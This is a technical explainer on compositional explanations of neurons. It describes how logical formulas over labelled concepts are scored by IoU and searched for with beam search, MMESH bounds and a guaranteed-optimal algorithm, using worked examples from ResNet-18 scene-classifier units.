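# Explaining neurons with logical combinations of concepts in vision and language models

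## Describing a unit with one labelled concept

A compositional explanation is a logical formula that describes when one unit of a neural network gives a high output. The formula combines concepts that people have labelled in a set of images or sentences, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", an example from an image classifier. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The units in a trained network have no names, and there are usually far too many to inspect by hand. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced the formulas. It built on *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which gives each unit a single label from a fixed list. Most of the techniques behind the formulas come from this earlier method, as does the problem they address.

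A single label can give the wrong idea of what a unit detects. Mu and Andreas searched for longer descriptions of unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in a version that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They found that the unit fires for sports fields in general (pitches, tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball stadiums, though not football fields). The single label that overlaps best with the places where it fires is "bullring", and anyone who saw only that label would conclude that the network contains a bullring detector. A formula joining several labels fits the unit considerably better.

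### Units, concepts and the probing dataset

A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel. Each channel applies a small filter at every position of an image and produces a grid of numbers called the activation map. Each number is the unit's activation at one position. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so there are 512 units to explain, and each has a coarse 7 by 7 activation map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The approach does not depend on convolution. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit as anything in a network that turns an input into a single number.

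Explaining a unit here means describing its behaviour over a whole dataset. A saliency map, by contrast, shows which parts of a picture mattered to one prediction. Probing differs too, because it examines a whole layer and can find concepts that are spread over many units and that no single unit reveals.

A concept is a function C(x) that returns 1 if the input x is an instance of the concept and 0 if it is not, with no values in between. For images, x is a single pixel, and the concept "water" returns 1 for every pixel that an annotator marked as water.

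The labels come from a probing dataset, a collection of annotated inputs used to compare a unit's activations with the concepts. It need not be the network's training data. Bau and colleagues assembled theirs, Broden, from five existing image collections. They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten example images. Mu and Andreas used the part of Broden that comes from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. This part has 1,105 concepts in four categories: scenes (such as "street"), objects ("flower"), parts ("headboard") and colours ("pink"). According to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that hosts ADE20K, the collection's images cover the scene categories of the larger databases SUN and Places. The classifier was trained on Places, so the probing images are at least similar in kind to its training images.

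These annotations cover a picture in different ways. Objects and parts are outlined pixel by pixel. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names, and a scene label applies to the full image. One pixel can therefore have several labels, so a pixel on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

"Bullring" is a scene label, listed among the scene categories in Hugging Face's *MIT Scene Parsing Benchmark*, which derives from ADE20K. So the concept consists of every pixel in every picture of a bullring, including any sky and spectators. Scene labels like unit 106's are common. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran the single-label method on the same kind of network and found that most of the labels it returned were scene concepts.

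### From activations to a label

The procedure first runs every probing image through the network and stores the unit's activation map for each one. It requires no training and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

The next step is to decide which activations count as firing. For each unit k, Bau and colleagues set a cut-off T that the unit's activation a exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images, so that P(a > T) = 0.005. Each unit needs its own cut-off because a value that is high for one may be ordinary for another. Since the 0.5% applies to the whole dataset rather than to each image, a unit may fire over a large part of one image and nowhere in many others.

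A 7 by 7 grid cannot be compared directly with an outline drawn in pixels, so the activation map has to grow. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the annotation, filling the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours. Every pixel whose enlarged value reaches the cut-off gets a 1, and every other pixel gets a 0. The result is the unit's mask. (Bau and colleagues set the cut-off on the original small maps and applied it to the enlarged ones, so the mask covers roughly rather than exactly 0.5% of the pixels. Mu and Andreas describe the cut-off in terms of the enlarged maps.)

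The mask and the concept are now the same sort of object, a 0 or a 1 for every pixel, and the method scores their agreement by intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k, C) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\,(M_k(x) \wedge C(x))}{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\,(M_k(x) \vee C(x))}$$

Here M is the mask of unit k. The numerator counts the pixels where the unit fires and the concept holds, and the denominator counts the pixels where at least one of the two is true. A score of 1 means that the mask and the concept coincide everywhere, and 0 means that they never overlap. Both sums run over the whole dataset, so the score is a single ratio, not an average of per-image scores. In the original method, the sums for a concept leave out any image with no label from that concept's category.

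The last step is to compute this score for every concept on the list and keep the highest. That concept becomes the unit's label.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a made-up example. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three, which are the pets. The calculation uses whole pictures instead of pixels but is otherwise the same.

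| Label | Unit fires and label holds | Unit fires or label holds | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| animal | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

"Pet" gets the highest IoU, as it should. If we measured only the share of pictures activating the unit that carry the label, "animal" and "pet" would both get a perfect score, because every pet is an animal. If we measured only the share of labelled pictures that activate the unit, "dog" and "cat" would score as well as "pet". IoU penalises labels that are too wide or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by corrupting the correct labels, either deleting half of them at random or adding surplus ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures, including IoU, passed both tests. The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a measure is reliable.

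Scores on real units are much lower than in the table. For unit 106 and "bullring", the IoU is 0.05. Scores are low partly because the mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels for every unit. A concept that covers a tenth of all pixels therefore cannot score above 0.05, even if the unit never fires outside it. The score for a very rare concept is also limited, because most of the mask has to fall outside the concept.

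A label with a low score can still be useful. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a unit in another scene classifier whose best label is "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09. They used that unit alone, with a simple cut-off, to separate airplanes from other objects in a different image collection. It reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The original method reported a unit as a detector of its concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. "Bullring" meets that threshold for unit 106, which suggests that passing it is weak evidence that a label is right.

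Some of these settings are conventions. The 2020 work on the airplane unit kept the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and it took its concept masks from a segmentation model, a network that labels pixels automatically, rather than from human annotators. La Rosa and colleagues object that any cut-off this high captures only a small part of what a unit does. The basic design is still in use. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) looks for the description whose locations in a probing dataset best match those of a unit's activations.

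### How a single label misleads

Without "pet" on the list in the six-picture example, the best remaining label is "dog", at 0.67, which is narrower than what the unit responds to. The same thing happened when unit 106 was labelled "bullring". Unit 7 in the same layer is labelled "vineyard", but Mu and Andreas, after looking at its longer formulas and the pictures that activate it, described it as a unit for fields of plants, including orchards and corn fields. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports a unit in an older network that the procedure labelled "crosswalk" and that people described as responding to horizontal lines. A crosswalk does have horizontal lines, so the label is not exactly wrong, but it names one typical case of something wider, and readers can't tell that from the label or its score.

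If "dog" is also removed, leaving only "cat" and "animal", then "animal" is the better match, scoring 0.50 against 0.33 for "cat", and the description covers more than the unit responds to. Unit 483 of the scene classifier seems to be a real example. "Water" matches it with an IoU of 0.14, but the best short formula that Mu and Andreas found excludes blue water. Their formula for unit 432 is attics, excluding the floor and any bed. Here the mismatch probably comes as much from the labels as from the unit. "Attic" is a scene label that covers the whole picture, so it will always be too wide for a unit that fires on only part of an attic, such as the sloping ceiling.

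A longer list of concepts might supply a better word in both of these situations, but it doesn't help when a unit fires for several unrelated things. Unit 21 gets the label "bookcase", with an IoU of 0.063, but it also fires for fire stations. Unit 314 fires for operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. Such units are usually called polysemantic, and the single-label method hides them by design because it keeps only the top concept. Bau and colleagues note that one unit may detect several concepts and that they chose the top-ranked label for their analysis. That choice is reasonable for their aim of measuring how closely single units align with single concepts, but it is poorly suited to finding out what else a unit responds to.

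The same coarseness makes different units look alike. "Pool table" is the best single label for 15 of the layer's 512 units. Units 3 and 17 are both labelled "auditorium", but Mu and Andreas inspected them and described unit 3 as responding to screens and unit 17 to flat areas.

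## Building logical formulas and searching for the best one

Formulas can separate units that share a single label, because there are vastly more formulas than labels. The 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used can be combined into far too many formulas to try them all, and how to find the best one has become a research topic.

### What counts as a formula

Two rules define the formulas:

1. Every concept is a formula.
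2. If L₁ and L₂ are formulas, then so are "L₁ AND L₂", "L₁ OR L₂" and "NOT L₁".

The second rule applies to its own results, so formulas can grow to any length. Like a concept, a formula returns 1 or 0 for each pixel x:

$$(L_1 \text{ AND } L_2)(x) = L_1(x) \wedge L_2(x), \qquad (L_1 \text{ OR } L_2)(x) = L_1(x) \vee L_2(x), \qquad (\text{NOT } L_1)(x) = \neg L_1(x)$$

Every formula therefore has a mask. AND keeps the pixels that two masks share, OR merges the masks, and NOT swaps the 0s and 1s. The score stays as it was for single labels, with the formula's mask in place of the concept's. The explanation of unit k is the formula with the highest IoU among all those with at most N concepts:

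$$L^*_k = \underset{L\,:\;\mathrm{length}(L)\, \le\, N}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{IoU}(k, L)$$

Without the limit N on formula length, there would be infinitely many candidates. Mu and Andreas used N = 10 for most of their work on images. Later papers usually use N = 3, since readers struggle with long formulas.

In the formulas for image units, NOT nearly always comes after AND, as in "AND NOT blue". "NOT blue" alone holds for most pixels in the dataset, so it can't match a unit that fires on 0.5% of them.

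Published formulas often omit brackets, so the reader has to work from left to right. The ten-concept formula for unit 106 joins eight kinds of sports ground with OR, ending with "badminton court", and then adds "AND (NOT football field) AND (NOT railing)". These exclusions apply to all eight kinds, because the search attaches each new concept to the whole formula built so far. Under the usual convention in logic, where AND binds more tightly than OR, they would apply only to badminton courts.

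### Beam search on ten pixels

Mu and Andreas used beam search, which extends only a few of the best partial formulas at each step. It starts by scoring every single concept and keeping the ten best. It then joins each of these ten to every concept, once with each connective (OR, AND, AND NOT), scores the results and keeps the ten best again. Each round adds one concept until the formulas reach the length limit. With 1,105 concepts and three connectives, a round produces about 33,000 new formulas.

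The example below uses a dataset of ten invented pixels, which is small enough to follow by hand. The concepts come from the real formula for unit 483.

| | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Unit fires | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| water | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| river | 3, 4, 7 |
| blue | 5, 6, 8 |

Pixels 9 and 10 have no label, and the unit does not fire there. "Water" covers two of the four pixels where the unit fires and adds two wrong ones, so the overlap is 2, the union is 6 and the IoU is 0.33. "River" also covers two but adds only one wrong pixel, so its IoU is 2/5 = 0.40. "Blue" covers none of them and scores 0. The single-label method would end here, with "river" as the unit's explanation.

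In the next round the search combines these concepts in pairs. Three concepts give twelve different pairs, and these are some of them:

| Formula | Mask | Overlap / union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 / 7 | 0.57 |
| water AND NOT blue | 1, 2 | 2 / 4 | 0.50 |
| river AND NOT blue | 3, 4, 7 | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
| water OR blue | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 | 2 / 7 | 0.29 |
| water AND river | none | 0 / 4 | 0 |

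"Water OR river" scores highest because it covers every pixel the unit responds to, though it also includes three extra pixels. In the third round, adding "AND NOT blue" removes two of these, pixels 5 and 6. The mask of "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is therefore pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the IoU rises to 4/5 = 0.80.

The best formula still gets pixel 7 wrong. Neither a longer formula nor a better search would fix this, because pixels 3, 4 and 7 are all labeled only "river" and every formula over these three concepts treats them alike. The formula "(Water AND NOT blue) OR river" also ties for the best score, with the same mask, because no river pixel in this dataset is blue.

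With only three concepts to choose from, a beam of ten discards almost nothing. In a real search, each round keeps only ten of about 33,000 formulas, and the search never returns to the rest. It can therefore miss a good formula whose first part scores badly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* gives an example from unit 56 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. A beam search limited to formulas of three concepts returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The best formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. To reach it, the search must first build "table OR chair", which has a very large surplus because it covers tables and chairs in every kind of room. That pair must have dropped out of the beam before the search could restrict it to dining rooms.

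### How many formulas there are

Scoring every formula would avoid such misses. If each formula grows by one new concept at a time, the number of formulas with at most n concepts is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} n_o^{\,k-1} \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} (c - i)$$

where c is the number of concepts and n_o the number of connectives. The product counts the ways to choose k different concepts in order, and the power of n_o counts the ways to fill the k − 1 gaps between them. For the ten-pixel example, with n = 3, the total is 3 + 18 + 54 = 75. This is somewhat too high, because the expression counts "water OR river" and "river OR water" separately.

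With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion possible formulas at length 3 and about 5 × 10³⁴ at length 10. Scoring each formula also requires comparing two masks pixel by pixel. In their paper on guaranteed optimal explanations, Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin estimate that the search takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. They convert this to roughly 400 million hours, assuming 0.005 seconds per formula. This looks like a mistake, because the figure is right only if each operation, rather than each formula, takes 0.005 seconds. At 0.005 seconds per formula, 12 billion formulas would take about two years, which is still too long for one unit out of 512.

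### Skipping candidates with bounds

Beam search avoids most of the 12 billion formulas but still computes tens of thousands of masks per unit, mostly for candidates that have no chance of being selected. La Rosa and colleagues' Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic (MMESH) identifies these candidates in advance. It quickly estimates each candidate's IoU from a few stored numbers, and the estimate is never lower than the true value.

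The search ranks the candidates by estimated score and computes their true scores from the top down. It can stop as soon as the next estimate is lower than the worst score in the current beam, because no remaining candidate can score higher than its estimate. The estimates must never be too low, or the search could eliminate the best candidate. Computer scientists call estimates with this property admissible. An estimate that is too high only makes the search compute a mask it didn't need.

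To get an estimate that is never too low, MMESH assumes the largest possible overlap with the unit's mask and the smallest possible surplus. Let m be the size of the unit's mask in one image. For a formula L already in the beam and a new concept C, let i_L and i_C be the sizes of their overlaps with the unit's mask, and s_L and s_C the sizes of their own masks. The bounds for the combined formula are then:

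| Combined formula | Overlap î, at most | Mask size ŝ, at least |
|---|---|---|
| L OR C | min(i_L + i_C, m) | max(s_L, s_C, s_L + s_C − o_max) |
| L AND C | min(i_L, i_C) | max(o_min, î) |
| L AND NOT C | min(i_L, m − i_C) | max(s_L − o_max, î) |

In the best case for OR, L and C cover different parts of the unit's mask, so their overlaps with it add up, at most to the whole mask. For AND, the combined overlap is at most the smaller of the two overlaps. For AND NOT, it is at most the smaller of L's overlap and the part of the unit's mask outside C.

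The terms o_max and o_min limit how far the masks of L and C can overlap each other, and they come from rectangles. Two masks can't share more pixels than the smallest boxes drawn around them, which gives o_max. They must share at least the area where the largest rectangles that fit inside them overlap, which gives o_min. MMESH adds up the bounds over all images x:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{\sum_x \hat{\imath}}{\sum_x m + \sum_x \hat{s} - \sum_x \hat{\imath}}$$

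Suppose the ten pixels form one image, and take "water OR river". The overlap is at most min(2 + 2, 4) = 4. If nothing is known about where the two masks lie, the combined mask might be as small as the larger one, which has 4 pixels. The estimate is then 4/(4 + 4 − 4) = 1.0, although the true score is 0.57. If the boxes around water and river do not touch, o_max is 0, the combined mask has at least 4 + 3 = 7 pixels, and the estimate falls to 4/(4 + 7 − 4) = 0.57, which matches the true score.

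For "water AND river" the estimate is 2/(4 + 2 − 2) = 0.50, far above the true score of 0. Still, a search that keeps only the single best pair and has already scored "water OR river" at 0.57 can discard "water AND river" without computing its mask.

La Rosa and colleagues measured how much each piece of information saves. They ran the search on 100 random units of ResNet-18 and counted the formulas whose true IoU it had to compute:

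| Information behind the estimate | Formulas scored per unit |
|---|---|
| None (plain beam search) | 39,656 |
| Sizes of the concept masks | 23,602 |
| Overlaps with the unit's mask | 5,990 |
| Overlaps, mask sizes and rectangles (MMESH) | 129 |

The rectangles reduce the count by the largest factor, 46. The average is 129, but the standard deviation is 712, so a few units must have needed far more. The time per unit fell from about 60 minutes to under 2 on the same graphics card. The researchers used the time saved to explain several activation ranges of each unit instead of only the highest.

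MMESH makes beam search faster without changing its result. Its proof covers only the candidates that the beam can reach, which do not include "(table OR chair) AND dining room".

### A search that cannot miss the best formula

In November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin published an algorithm that does find such formulas, and revised the paper in May 2026. It also uses bounds, but they cover every formula the search could still build from a given starting point, not just the next candidate. If the upper bound on the scores of formulas that begin with "blue" doesn't exceed a score already found, the search can drop all of them.

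Such bounds have to be tight, or they exclude nothing. La Rosa and Gilpin tighten them by sorting pixels according to how many labels they have. They call a pixel with exactly one label unique and a pixel with several labels common. In the example, pixels 5 and 6 are common, because they are both water and blue, and the other labelled pixels are unique. The IoU then splits into four counts:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I^U + I^C}{m + E^U + E^C}$$

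I counts the pixels where the formula holds and the unit fires. E counts the surplus, where the formula holds and the unit does not fire. The superscripts U and C stand for unique and common pixels, and m is again the size of the unit's mask, this time over the whole dataset. The value is the same as before:

| Formula | I (unique) | I (common) | E (unique) | E (common) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
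| water | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| river | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0/7 = 0 |
| water OR river | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The split helps because each operator's effect on unique pixels can be predicted exactly, without looking at a mask. A unique pixel has only one label, so it can't belong to two concepts. OR therefore adds the unique counts of its two sides, AND removes all unique pixels, and AND NOT keeps all the unique pixels on its left side.

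Only the counts of common pixels are uncertain, so the algorithm computes a minimum and a maximum for them. One example is the surplus of "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The dataset has two common pixels where the unit does not fire, and blue covers two such pixels, so it covers them all. Excluding blue therefore leaves none, and the bound is exactly 0.80. The MMESH bound would be 1.0 if it used only the mask sizes. The algorithm also stores a table of which concepts ever share a pixel. When the two sides of a formula never share one, the common counts are exact as well.

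For the continuations, the algorithm calculates the most that the remaining concepts could add. If two more are allowed, it sums the two largest overlaps that any concepts have in each image, as if they never coincided, so real concepts can't add more than this. The method depends on a short length limit because the best conceivable IoU approaches 1 for every starting point as the limit rises.

The ten-pixel example shows how pruning works when formulas are limited to two concepts. A formula that starts from "blue" and adds a concept with OR keeps blue's surplus of three pixels. Its overlap is at most 2, since no concept has more, so its IoU is at most 2/(4 + 3) = 0.29. With AND or AND NOT, the overlap stays at 0. "River" alone scores 0.40, so the search drops every formula that starts from "blue" without scoring any of them.

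The full procedure is a best-first search, which always works on the most promising entry in a queue:

1. Compute the four counts for every concept, and from them the highest and lowest IoU that each way of continuing could lead to.
2. Put these entries in a queue, ordered by the highest IoU they could reach.
3. Take the top entry. If its estimate comes from totals over the dataset, which are fast but loose, replace it with a sharper one computed image by image, and put the entry back.
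4. If the sharper estimate still puts it on top and the formula can grow, extend it with every concept and every connective, and add the results to the queue.
5. If the entry stands for a finished formula, compute its true IoU. Use the exact counts found along the way to correct other entries that begin with the same sub-formula.
6. Whenever a higher guaranteed score turns up, delete all entries that can't reach it. Stop when the queue is empty.

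The guarantee holds because the search removes an entry only when the upper bound on its score is below a score that some other formula is certain to reach, so it never removes the best formula.

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the algorithm on 50 random units of ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam of five for the comparison methods. They used three probing datasets of increasing difficulty: Cityscapes (street scenes), an extended version of ADE20K, and Broden. They also put their new bounds into an ordinary beam search. The times are average seconds per unit:

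| Probing dataset | Concepts | Pixels with several labels | Plain beam search | Beam with MMESH | Beam with new bounds | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | none | 2.8 | 10.4 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ADE20K, extended | 847 | none | 450 | 38 | 12 | 91 |
| Broden | 1,198 | many | 5,929 | 102 | 123 | 5,768 |

On Cityscapes and the extended ADE20K, the optimal search computed the true IoU of only one formula per unit. No pixel in these datasets has two labels, so the four counts are always exact and the first finished formula to reach the top of the queue is the best one. The lack of overlap also makes these cases easier because AND gives an empty mask and AND NOT changes nothing, which leaves OR as the only useful operator.

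Broden, where labels often overlap, is the realistic test. For each unit, the optimal search computed about 130 million estimates but only 47 true scores, and it took roughly 96 minutes, as long as plain beam search. All 512 units of the layer would take 34 days on one graphics card, compared with about 15 hours for beam search with MMESH. Beam search with the new bounds is about as fast as MMESH on Broden and much faster for long formulas. On the extended ADE20K, it took under half a minute per unit for formulas of 20 concepts, while MMESH took almost 27 minutes.

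The optimal search is slowest on units that match nothing well, because thousands of formulas have similar bounds and few can be excluded. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and reserving the optimal search for units that turn out to be interpretable. They also expect trouble where almost every input has several labels, as in Mu and Andreas's sentence-pair data.

### How often beam search misses

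La Rosa and Gilpin used the best formulas to check how good the beam search results were. They compared the two searches on Broden for three networks trained on Places. The IoU columns show averages over only the units where the searches returned different formulas.

| Network | Units with a non-optimal beam formula | Average IoU, beam | Average IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
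| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* add a fourth network, EfficientViT, with 26%.

These shares somewhat overstate the failures because they include formulas that have the same IoU as the optimum and only connect the same concepts differently, in some cases with a NOT that makes no difference on any image. Such ties account for 17% of the cases in ResNet-18 and 27% in DenseNet-161. Without them, beam search fell short of the best possible IoU for about 7% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet-161. The beam was also half as wide as Mu and Andreas's, so their search may have missed fewer.

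The gains are small. In ResNet-18, an improvement of 0.004 on 9% of the units raises the layer's average by less than 0.0005, so any conclusion drawn from average scores under beam search still holds.

The wording of individual formulas is less reliable. For unit 39 of ResNet-18, beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044. The optimal formula was "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with an IoU of 0.047. A reader would conclude from the first formula that the unit detects bedding and from the second that it fires for unrelated things, although their IoUs differ by only 0.003.

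Sometimes the optimal formula is clearly the better description. For a unit in DenseNet-161, beam search gave "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed" (0.047), with the same exclusions that Mu and Andreas found for unit 432 in ResNet-18. The optimal formula is "(wall OR ceiling) AND attic" (0.054), which describes where the unit fires instead of where it doesn't. In other cases the optimal formula is stranger than the one it replaces. For unit 41 of ResNet-18, "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" scores 0.0691 and "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" scores 0.0687, though most people would probably find "meat" more plausible than "pink AND mountain".

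So an exact search finds the formula with the highest score, but it can't establish that the formula is the right description. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that quite different formulas can have almost the same IoU, and they suggest reporting all those within some margin of the best. That would give a more honest account of units like 39, but readers would have to consider several formulas per unit.

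### Formulas that the search never builds

The algorithm's result is optimal only among formulas that use no concept twice and are built by adding one concept at a time to the whole formula so far. Mu and Andreas's beam search builds formulas in the same way, although their definition allows many more. For example, the definition allows "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", but neither search can produce it because it joins two parts that each contain two concepts.

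Because the search adds one concept at a time, it cannot build some formulas that may well be needed to describe a unit. For example, a unit that fires for tables in dining rooms and beds in bedrooms would require "(table AND dining room) OR (bed AND bedroom)". The closest formula the search can build is something like "(table AND dining room) OR bed", which also includes beds in shop windows and hospital wards. The search cannot even build some three-concept formulas. "Bed AND NOT (brown AND bedroom)" excludes only beds that are both brown and in a bedroom, and no sequence of single additions has that meaning. La Rosa and Gilpin think that describing units with several unrelated concepts will probably require both longer formulas and fewer limits on their structure, and their slides list the one-at-a-time rule among the assumptions to relax next.

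The guarantee also assumes that a connective never returns 1 for a pixel where both sides are 0. OR, AND and AND NOT all satisfy this. "A implies B" does not, because it holds wherever A is absent, so it would be true for most of the dataset. With such a connective, splitting pixels into unique and common ones would no longer give the IoU, and the guarantee would fail.

These connectives compare labels at a single pixel, so they cannot express that a lamp stands on a table. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work. In 2022, Harth added operators for relative position that work on the 7 by 7 grid of the unit's activation map. "A WITH B" keeps the cells of A in any image that also contains B. "A CLOSE TO B" keeps only the cells of A within two cells of B. EXPAND widens a single concept to neighbouring cells, for units that also fire just beyond the edge of an object.

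These operators improved the scores, but the formulas still fit poorly. People who studied a unit's activations and then predicted them by hand did better than the formulas on all four units tested. One participant said that a unit responded to the places in a room from which someone could reach a table or another surface. CLOSE TO captures this only roughly, because two things that are close together in a picture can be far apart in the room.

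## How much better formulas fit, and what the score leaves out

Mu and Andreas explained all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, gradually raising the limit on formula length. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. They saw little gain beyond ten concepts, so they set the limit there.

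The second and third concepts account for about two-thirds of the total gain. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) ran the same method on the same layer and got averages of 0.058, 0.076 and 0.085 for one, two and three concepts. The next seven concepts together add only about 0.014.

Unit 106, the one with the misleading label "bullring", gained far more than the average unit:

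| Maximum length | Formula for unit 106 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bullring | 0.05 |
| 3 | bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court | 0.12 |
| 10 | (bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court OR tennis court OR baseball field OR baseball stadium OR batter's box OR badminton court) AND NOT football field AND NOT railing | 0.17 |

The three-concept formula is already enough to tell a reader that the unit has to do with sports grounds.

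Mu and Andreas report that the average increase is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but raising the limit to ten concepts couldn't have lowered the best score, because the search still considers shorter formulas. The size of the gain matters more, and it depends heavily on how IoU behaves when the unit's mask is so small.

### Almost every unit gets its own formula

To see how well formulas separate units that share a label, Mu and Andreas counted how often each formula occurred among the 512 units:

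| Maximum length | Units per formula, on average | Formulas that belong to only one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

The percentages are shares of formulas, not units. At length 1, the 512 units share about 196 labels. About 82 of those labels (42%) are assigned to only one unit each, so only about 16% of the units have a label to themselves. Mu and Andreas conclude that the units are much more specialised than single labels suggest.

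Much of this uniqueness would arise by chance, because there are so many possible formulas. If each unit drew one of the 1,105 labels at random, about 79% of the labels drawn would belong to only one unit. The real figure is 42%, so the units are concentrated on certain labels. But if each unit drew a random formula from the roughly 12 billion with up to three concepts, the chance of even one repeat would be less than one in ten thousand, so uniqueness would be close to 100% even if the formulas had nothing to do with the units.

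Formulas also count as different when they differ by a single word. Several units have "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and others have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". Most readers would call all of them bathroom units. A reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper asked how similar the units' formulas were, but counting exact repeats doesn't measure that. Explaining each unit twice, using separate halves of the images, would be more informative. If the two formulas for one unit differed as much as the formulas for two different units, having a unique formula would mean very little.

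### Why 0.099 is a low score

An IoU of 0.099 means that of the pixels where the unit fires or the formula holds, only about one in ten satisfies both conditions. If the two masks are the same size, each shares 18% of its pixels with the other.

Part of the reason is that the unit's small mask puts a ceiling on the score, as it does for single labels. To work out the ceiling, let |M| be the size of the unit's mask and |L| the size of the formula's mask. Their overlap can't be larger than the smaller mask, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one:

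$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|} \;\le\; \frac{\min(|M|, |L|)}{\max(|M|, |L|)}$$

When the formula's mask L is larger than the unit's mask M, the score can be at most |M| / |L|. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, so a formula that covers 5% cannot score above 0.1. A known score also limits how many pixels the formula can cover. The ten-concept formula for unit 106 scores 0.17, so it covers at most about 3% of the pixels.

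Each concept added with OR makes the formula's mask larger. Once that mask is larger than the unit's, each further addition lowers the highest score the formula can reach. Scene labels have the largest effect because they cover whole pictures. A unit that fired on a quarter of the area of every tennis court picture, and never in other pictures, would identify tennis courts perfectly, but "tennis court" would score only 0.25.

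Scores can be much higher when a unit's training target resembles the label. Bykov and colleagues tested the output units of an object detector, where each unit's correct label is known, and found an average IoU of 0.84 for the correct labels and 0.008 for random ones. The hidden units of a scene classifier were not trained to match an annotator's outlines, so 0.84 is not a fair target for them. Still, much of their behavior remains unexplained, which Mu and Andreas suggest could be due to noisy activations, units that make mistakes, or concepts missing from the annotations.

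### When another concept raises the score

Suppose a formula overlaps the unit's mask in I pixels and their union has U pixels, so that its IoU is I/U. We now use OR to add a concept that shares no pixels with the formula. The unit fires on h of the new pixels (hits) and does not fire on the other e (false alarms). The hits raise the overlap but not the union, which already includes the unit's whole mask. The score therefore rises when

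$$\frac{I + h}{U + e} > \frac{I}{U} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{h}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

A new concept improves the score whenever its ratio of hits to false alarms is higher than the current IoU. (If the concept shares pixels with the formula, only the pixels it adds count.) At an IoU of 0.06, a concept needs just over 6 hits for every 100 false alarms, so it can be wrong on 94% of its pixels and still improve the score.

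For example, if a unit fires on 1,000 pixels and a label overlaps 120 of them, with a union of 2,000, the IoU is 120/2,000 = 0.06. Adding a concept that covers 20 more pixels where the unit fires and 200 where it doesn't raises the IoU to 140/2,200 = 0.064. After ten such additions it is 320/4,000 = 0.08, a third higher than at the start, even though each added concept is wrong on 91% of its pixels.

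A completely unrelated concept would not pass, because the unit fires on about one pixel in 200 and the ratio would be about 0.005, far below 0.06. But a concept that tends to appear in the same kind of picture may well pass, and the search can try more than a thousand concepts.

Percentage gains, including the 68% for ten concepts, are large partly because the starting scores were low. In an earlier layer of the same ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues found an average IoU of only 0.012 for single labels. Three-concept formulas nearly doubled it, to 0.024, while in the last layer they raised the score by 46%. The larger percentage gain in the earlier layer doesn't show that formulas work better there.

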